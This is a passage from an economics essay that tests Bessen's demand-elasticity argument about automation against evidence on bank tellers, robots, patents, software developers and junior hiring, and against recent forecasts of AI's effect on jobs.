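Bessen's best-known example from the computer age is the bank teller. Cash machines took over the routine work of handing out money and made branches cheaper to run, so banks opened more branches. According to his figures, which Quartz repeats in *Every automation wave in history created more jobs than it destroyed*, a branch in the average urban market needed 20 tellers in 1988 and 13 in 2004, while the number of urban branches rose by 43 percent. In the 2016 column, Bessen reports that the number of full-time-equivalent tellers grew after the machines became widespread, and concludes that demand was elastic.

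The branch figures do not support that conclusion. With 13 tellers per urban branch instead of 20, banks needed 54 percent more branches to keep the same number of tellers. The number of branches rose 43 percent, which implies about 7 percent fewer tellers in urban branches. Even if cash machines caused every new opening, the elasticity would be roughly 0.8. They probably didn't cause them all, because in 1994 Congress removed most of the barriers to opening branches across state lines. If the total number of tellers grew, some of the growth must have come from outside these urban branches or from other years.

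Teller employment has fallen well below its peak since the late 2000s. Some people blame online and mobile banking, which lets customers avoid branches, while others emphasise bank mergers and cost-cutting after the 2008 financial crisis. Under Bessen's model, another possible cause is that customers already had as many branches as they wanted. Saturation alone would stop the number of branches from growing, but American banks have closed thousands of them, which fits the other two explanations better. If online and mobile banking was the main cause, tellers lost work to a substitute, much as carriage makers did when the car arrived. The rule describes what happens when a service becomes cheaper to produce, but it does not predict whether customers will switch to a different one.

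### Robots

Acemoglu and Restrepo's evidence on robots is less favourable to workers. They compare US commuting zones (local labour markets) by how many people worked in industries that later adopted industrial robots. To exclude causes specific to American industries, they measure the spread of robots by adoption in European countries that were ahead of the United States in using them. Between 1990 and 2007, one more robot per thousand workers reduced the share of a zone's population in work by 0.39 percentage points and wages by 0.77 percent.

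Other areas gain from cheaper goods and from the profits that robots generate, so the national effects are smaller. Acemoglu and Restrepo estimate that employment falls by 0.2 percentage points, or about 3.3 jobs per robot, and wages fall by 0.42 percent. These national estimates depend on their model of trade between areas, so they come less directly from the data than the local ones.

The losses are compatible with Bessen's rule. The car industry had 38 percent of the robots, and his estimate of its demand elasticity in 2007 is only 0.15, so he would expect automation to cut jobs there. Acemoglu and Restrepo find that their result doesn't depend on the car industry, but the other large users of robots were also mostly in manufacturing. Their own explanation is that robots take over tasks from workers. They find no similar losses from other information technology or from investment in general.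 To separate the two explanations, researchers would need to study robots in an industry with large unmet demand.

Other robot studies have reached different results from theirs. In his 2019 column, *Automation and jobs when technology boosts employment*, Bessen cites two that find no effect on employment and one, by Koch and colleagues, in which firms that adopted robots hired more people. The positive result is weak evidence about whole industries, because some of the new jobs may replace jobs at competitors. A firm faces more elastic demand than its industry does, since it can win customers from rivals by cutting its price.

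### Patents and occupations since 1850

Schmidt and colleagues studied a much longer period, from 1850 to 2010. They used a language model to describe the tasks of each US census occupation in every decade, and measured how closely the text of new patents matched each task. Employment then grew more slowly in occupations whose tasks were, on average, more exposed to new technology. For a given average exposure, employment grew faster if the exposure was concentrated in a few tasks, because workers could spend more time on the others. This supports Bessen's distinction between partial and full automation, although the pattern does not hold for 1880–1920, when the census changed how it defined occupations.

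The kind of task also mattered. Exposure to technology that matched manual tasks was associated with job losses throughout. For cognitive tasks, it was associated with job gains until the 1960s and losses afterwards, so a long record of technology helping one type of worker did not guarantee that it would continue to do so.

The result closest to Bessen's rule is that from 1910, when the census began to record industries, an increase in patents relevant to an industry went with higher employment across all its occupations. Elastic demand would produce this pattern, but Schmidt and colleagues do not base the result on measured elasticities, and many patents are for new products rather than cheaper ways of making old ones. New products can create demand that did not exist before, which may be why this finding differs from Autor and Salomons's earlier result that employment in an industry falls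 as its productivity rises.

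## Using the argument to forecast AI's effect on jobs

### The 2018 forecast

In the NBER paper, Bessen applied his rule to AI's effects over the next 10 to 20 years. He expected AI to automate some tasks in most occupations but to completely automate very few, possibly including some driving and warehouse jobs. Because most jobs would still need people, demand would determine whether an industry gained or lost workers. Bessen predicted no mass unemployment, but he expected some occupations to lose jobs, others to gain them, and workers to have difficulty moving between them.

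Bessen based this partly on what computers had already done. The first fully automatic system for loan applications dates from 1972, and the first commercial AI system for detecting credit fraud from 1987. Software for searching documents in lawsuits had spread while the number of paralegals grew. He thought that if new AI served the same industries as these older systems, the elasticity of demand would stay about the same or fall modestly. Entirely new products might add unforeseen jobs.

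Bessen limited the forecast to two decades because demand for services such as finance and health care might saturate by then, and because AI might become able to replace people completely in many more occupations.

Bessen expected partial automation because the AI of 2018 failed "miserably" at many of the tasks that make up a job. That reason is much weaker in late 2026, when AI agents often complete software tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more. In the OpenAI report *The AI jobs transition framework*, Richmond (2026) thinks AI may already be able to do almost everything a remote customer service worker does.

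But people still do some tasks for other reasons. Many customers prefer to speak to a person, most US jurisdictions require a human court reporter to certify each transcript, and teachers have to be in the classroom. Most jobs therefore still look likely to be only partly automated in the near term, though this now depends more on law, trust and physical presence than Bessen assumed.

### Software developers

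Software development is the natural test of the forecast because, as Narayanan and Kapoor (2026) point out in *Why AI hasn’t replaced software engineers, and won’t*, it is the profession where AI capabilities are furthest along. Bessen's *Why AI hasn’t killed software developer jobs* (2026) reports that the United States had 2.5 million software developers in February 2026, over 400,000 more than when ChatGPT appeared in November 2022. Bessen measures their productivity as software output, adjusted for price changes, divided by the number of developers. Productivity grew 3.9 percent a year from 2003 to 2022 and 6.0 percent a year from 2022 to 2025. Output grew faster still, at about 9.3 percent a year, so the industry needed more developers.

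Bessen concludes that demand for software is elastic enough for productivity gains to add jobs. The figures don't establish this, because output can also grow for reasons unrelated to price. Businesses may move more of their work online, incomes may rise, or a new kind of product may appear. Output growth is roughly

growth in output = g + ε × growth in productivity,

where g is how fast demand would have grown at unchanged prices, and ε is the price elasticity. The formula assumes that the price falls as fast as productivity rises. With output growing by 9.3 percent a year and productivity by 6.0 percent, several combinations of g and ε fit equally well.

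| Demand growth at unchanged prices (g), % a year | Implied elasticity (ε) | Effect of productivity growth on jobs, % a year |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.55 | +3.3 |
| 3.3 | 1.00 | 0 |
| 6.0 | 0.55 | −2.7 |

Developer jobs grow by 3.3 percent a year in every row. In the last row, they would have grown by 6 percent a year without the productivity gains. Bessen's data therefore show that an occupation can grow while its productivity rises, but not that the productivity gains made developer jobs grow.

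Bessen also uses "elastic" more broadly here than in his model. He attributes the growth in demand to better quality and new products as well as to lower prices. All three can create jobs, but a forecaster needs to separate them to predict the effect of the next price cut.

The 9.3 percent output figure is uncertain because Bessen doesn't say which years it covers. Adding 400,000 developers in little more than three years means growth of over 5 percent a year, well above the 3.3 percent his figures imply. The 9.3 percent may be an average since 2003.

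He accepts that the trend could reverse if customers stopped wanting new or improved software, or if AI could produce it without human labour. For now, he argues, people still have to design products and check that the software matches the design. He also warns that occupations with less elastic demand could lose many jobs.

### Slower growth and fewer junior hires

Employment growth looks weaker in a broader count of programming jobs. *AI and Coder Employment* (Crane and Soto, 2026), a Federal Reserve Board study, groups software developers with programmers, web developers and other occupations that depend heavily on coding. Employment in this group of about 5.7 million people grew about 4.9 percent a year before ChatGPT's release and about 1 percent a year afterwards.

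At 1 percent a year, coding occupations as a whole would have gained fewer than 200,000 jobs while developers alone gained 400,000. If both sets of figures are right, the other coding occupations lost more than 200,000 jobs. Some of that loss may reflect changes in job titles, since Bessen notes that the title "computer programmer" has been declining for decades.

To separate what happened to coders from what happened to their employers, Crane and Soto calculate how coder employment would have grown if coders had remained a constant share of each industry's workforce. Actual growth fell short of this by about 3 percentage points a year more after ChatGPT's release than before it. Over three years, that amounts to roughly 500,000 jobs, though Crane and Soto caution against reading this as the number of jobs AI eliminated. Many of the affected workers would have found other work, and a 2022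 tax change that made software development more expensive may also have contributed to the shortfall. The result often loses statistical significance under narrower or broader definitions of coders.

This shortfall does not directly test Bessen's rule. If AI makes software cheaper and software companies expand, the calculation counts the expansion as industry growth and so leaves out the effect that could save coders' jobs. In Crane and Soto's historical check, for example, bank tellers' share of banking jobs fell sharply after 1980, but their total number stayed roughly flat because the industry grew. The software industry has not yet grown enough to help coders in this way. Employment in computer systems design, which employs more coders than any other industry, has fallen by about 1.25 percent a year since ChatGPT's release, after growing by more than 3 percent a year before the pandemic.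 Crane and Soto think companies hired too many people during the pandemic and may simply have returned to trend.

The clearest losses are among young workers. In *Canaries in the Coal Mine?*, Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026) used monthly payroll records covering 3.5 to 5 million employees and ranked occupations by AI exposure, the share of tasks that AI could do or greatly speed up. Between November 2022 and June 2026, employment of 22- to 25-year-olds fell by about 11 percent in the two most exposed fifths of occupations and rose by about 10 percent in the other three. Young workers' employment in the exposed occupations was therefore 19 percent lower than it would have been if it had grown as fast as in the others. Experienced workers had no comparable gap, and total employment in the most exposed fifth grew by about 4 percent.

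Demand elasticity alone cannot explain a gap between age groups. Junior and senior developers often work on the same product, so they face the same change in demand when its price falls. The difference has to come from how easily AI replaces each group. Brynjolfsson and colleagues find that the declines are concentrated in occupations where people use AI mainly to automate tasks, while employment is flat or rising where they use it mainly to support their own work. One possible explanation is that AI is better at the written, formal knowledge graduates bring from their courses than at what people learn through experience.

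AI may not be the main cause. The gap shrinks when Brynjolfsson and colleagues control for education, and it is smaller in national surveys than in their payroll data. *What is really happening to jobs?* (2026), a review from the Stanford Institute for Economic Policy Research, cites two studies in which hiring in exposed occupations began to fall after US interest rates rose in March 2022 but before ChatGPT's release. The spread of remote work, which makes it harder to train new staff, is another possible cause. According to the review, AI is a more plausible cause from 2024 onwards, when it was more capable and more firms used it.

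Data for the whole labour market so far fit Bessen's forecast of no mass unemployment. According to SIEPR, unemployment since 2022 has risen by 0.77 percentage points among the workers most exposed to AI and by 0.85 points among the least exposed. In a Census Bureau survey, only 5 percent of firms reported that AI had affected their employment, with as many reporting gains as losses. Brookings notes that the mix of occupations changed over the past three years at about the same pace as after the arrival of commercial computing in 1984 and the commercial internet in 1996. But these are early results for a technology that is still improving quickly, and Brookings considers them a weak guide to what comes next.

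### Elasticity in other forecasts

In *AI and the Supply and Demand for Labor*, Chandar describes a *Wall Street Journal* panel of 16 economists who all expected AI to raise productivity but disagreed about its effect on jobs. Five predicted a net loss of jobs, eight no change and two a net gain. Several recent forecasts try to narrow this disagreement by adding demand to the usual measures of AI exposure.

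Richmond estimates this elasticity for more than 900 US occupations. For each one, Richmond gives OpenAI's GPT-5.4 model a description of the work and asks how much more customers would buy over the next two to three years if the price of what the occupation produces fell by 10 percent and quality stayed the same. An answer of 15 percent more gives an elasticity of 1.5. The estimates are low for firefighters and home health aides, and among the highest for graphic designers and software developers.

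Richmond groups jobs by combining these elasticities with AI exposure and "human necessity", meaning that a job needs a person for legal, personal or physical reasons. The table shows the groups. Observed use is the estimated share of working time spent on tasks for which people already use ChatGPT. The last column gives the change in unemployment from the first quarter of 2024 to the first quarter of 2026.

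| Group | Share of jobs | Defining features | Observed use | Rise in unemployment (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Higher automation risk | 18% | High exposure, little need for a person, weak demand response | 23.8% | 0.3 |
| Will reorganise | 24% | High exposure, strong need for a person, weak demand response | 14.9% | 0.3 |
| Could grow with AI | 12% | High exposure, strong demand response | 22.7% | 0.3 |
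| Less immediate change | 46% | No clear pressure in one direction | 6.4% | 0.6 |

The second group may lose jobs even though its work still needs people. A court may require a human lawyer, but if each lawyer can handle more cases and lower fees bring in few new clients, firms will need fewer lawyers.

Richmond presents the high use of ChatGPT in at-risk jobs as support for the framework. But use is almost as high in the jobs that could grow, so it confirms at most the exposure measure. Unemployment has also risen equally in both groups. These data do not yet test the elasticities, which Richmond acknowledges are the least directly observed part of the framework.

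The model's elasticity estimates may also be inaccurate. For teachers it gives 0.3 to 0.45, while a study of Wisconsin teachers that Richmond cites as broadly consistent found 0.72. Few of the estimates are high enough to predict job growth once costs other than labour are included. If labour is 60 percent of a product's cost, elasticity must exceed about 1.7 for jobs to grow, even when buyers receive the whole saving, and the highest estimates are around 1.8.

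Imas and Shukla combine elasticity with the number of tasks in a job. They draw on a model by Joshua Gans and Avi Goldfarb in which a job's output is the product of the quality of all its tasks, so doing one task badly reduces the value of the others. When a machine takes over a task, the worker has more time for the remaining tasks and does them better. Suppose a job has ten tasks, quality is proportional to the time spent, and a machine does one task as well as the worker did. Each remaining task gets 10/9 as much time, and output rises by a factor of (10/9)^9, or about 2.6. This large gain depends heavily on the assumption that quality rises in proportion to time. It also makes demand more important, because customers would have to buy about 2.6 times as much to keep every worker employed.

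On this reasoning, a high exposure score can be less alarming than a low one. A management consultant does at least seven or eight tasks, many of which AI can help with, and may become more valuable as a result. A long-haul truck driver mostly drives, so if trucks can drive themselves reliably, cheaper freight will not save the driver's job, however elastic the demand for freight is. About 3 million Americans drive trucks for a living, and companies such as Aurora Innovation and Kodiak Robotics already run autonomous trucks on some routes. Richmond's exposure measure covers only language models, so it would largely miss this risk.

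In the simulation in *Displacement Is Endogenous*, people lose jobs even when elasticity is above 1. AI raises unemployment by 7.2 percentage points at an elasticity of 1.5, and the rise is statistically indistinguishable from zero only at an elasticity of 8, where it is 0.3 points. Bessen's rule assumes that people fill every new position. In the simulation, AI systems take about a third of all positions, so the number of filled positions would have to grow by half to keep the same number of people in work.

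In this model, cheaper AI raises unemployment less because it encourages firms to expand. At an elasticity of 2, unemployment rises by 4.1 points when an AI system costs 70 percent of a human wage, and by 9.2 points when it costs the same as a person. At equal cost, firms grow less, but AI systems still fill many of the openings because they apply in every period, never hold out for higher pay and, unlike people, are never wrongly screened out. The rise is still 8.5 points when each AI system sends one application per period instead of five. However, the model holds wages fixed. Its elasticities also describe demand for a single firm's output, so they are not comparable with those in Bessen's model.

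### Missing data and the Jevons paradox

These forecasts depend on elasticities that hardly anyone has measured for the services AI is likely to affect. In 2018, Bessen called for research on how demand responds to AI. Imas, an economist at the University of Chicago, has called for a "Manhattan Project" to collect more economic data in real time, according to The Argument. Price elasticities across the whole economy would be the most useful new data for applying Bessen's rule. Records of prices and sales would not be enough to estimate them, as the software case shows. Researchers would need to find products whose prices fell because production became cheaper, and compare their sales with those of similar products whose prices did not change.

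Without such data, many people argue by analogy that AI will increase the demand for workers. They cite the "Jevons paradox," named after the economist William Stanley Jevons, who observed in 1865 that more efficient steam engines led Britain to burn more coal because people found so many new uses for cheaper steam power. The comparison is partly sound. Coal use equals the steam power people want divided by the power they get from each ton, just as employment in Bessen's model equals demand divided by output per hour. Greater efficiency therefore increases the use of coal or labor only if the elasticity of demand is above 1.

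The label is misleading when people treat this as a law or take higher sales as proof of it, because sales can rise a lot while employment falls.

Labour also differs from coal because AI can replace workers. A more efficient steam engine still burned coal, but a company that wants more software may get it by running more AI systems. Cheaper AI could then lead companies to use much more AI without employing more people. According to *Helping People Choose Careers in the Age of AI*, the paradox therefore applies to jobs only if demand responds strongly to price and the work still needs human skills that AI cannot easily replace.

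### How speed changes the timetable

Even where both conditions hold, demand may not stay elastic for long. On the curve Bessen fitted to cotton, demand turned inelastic after productivity had risen about ninefold. The table shows how long a ninefold rise takes at different rates of productivity growth.

| Productivity growth a year | Years until demand turns inelastic |
|---|---|
| 2.9% (cotton) | 78 |
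| 6.0% (software developers, 2022–2025) | 38 |
| 30% (hypothetical) | 8.5 |

This is an illustration rather than a forecast, because no one knows whether demand for software or legal advice follows a curve like the one for cloth, or how far along that curve those industries already are. Prices may also fall more slowly than productivity rises.

The calculation does show a weakness in Bessen's expectation that elasticity would change little over 10 to 20 years. Productivity growth of 3 percent a year compounds to a 1.8-fold increase over 20 years, which would leave most markets at a similar point on their curve, but growth of 30 percent a year compounds to a 190-fold increase. His expectation therefore assumes that AI lowers costs at roughly the historical pace.

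Fast productivity growth also removes the cushion that population growth and shorter working hours gave cotton jobs for some sixty years. If those two trends again raised the number of workers needed by 2 percent a year, but productivity grew by 30 percent a year, then with the same demand curve, jobs would peak about seven months after demand turned inelastic.
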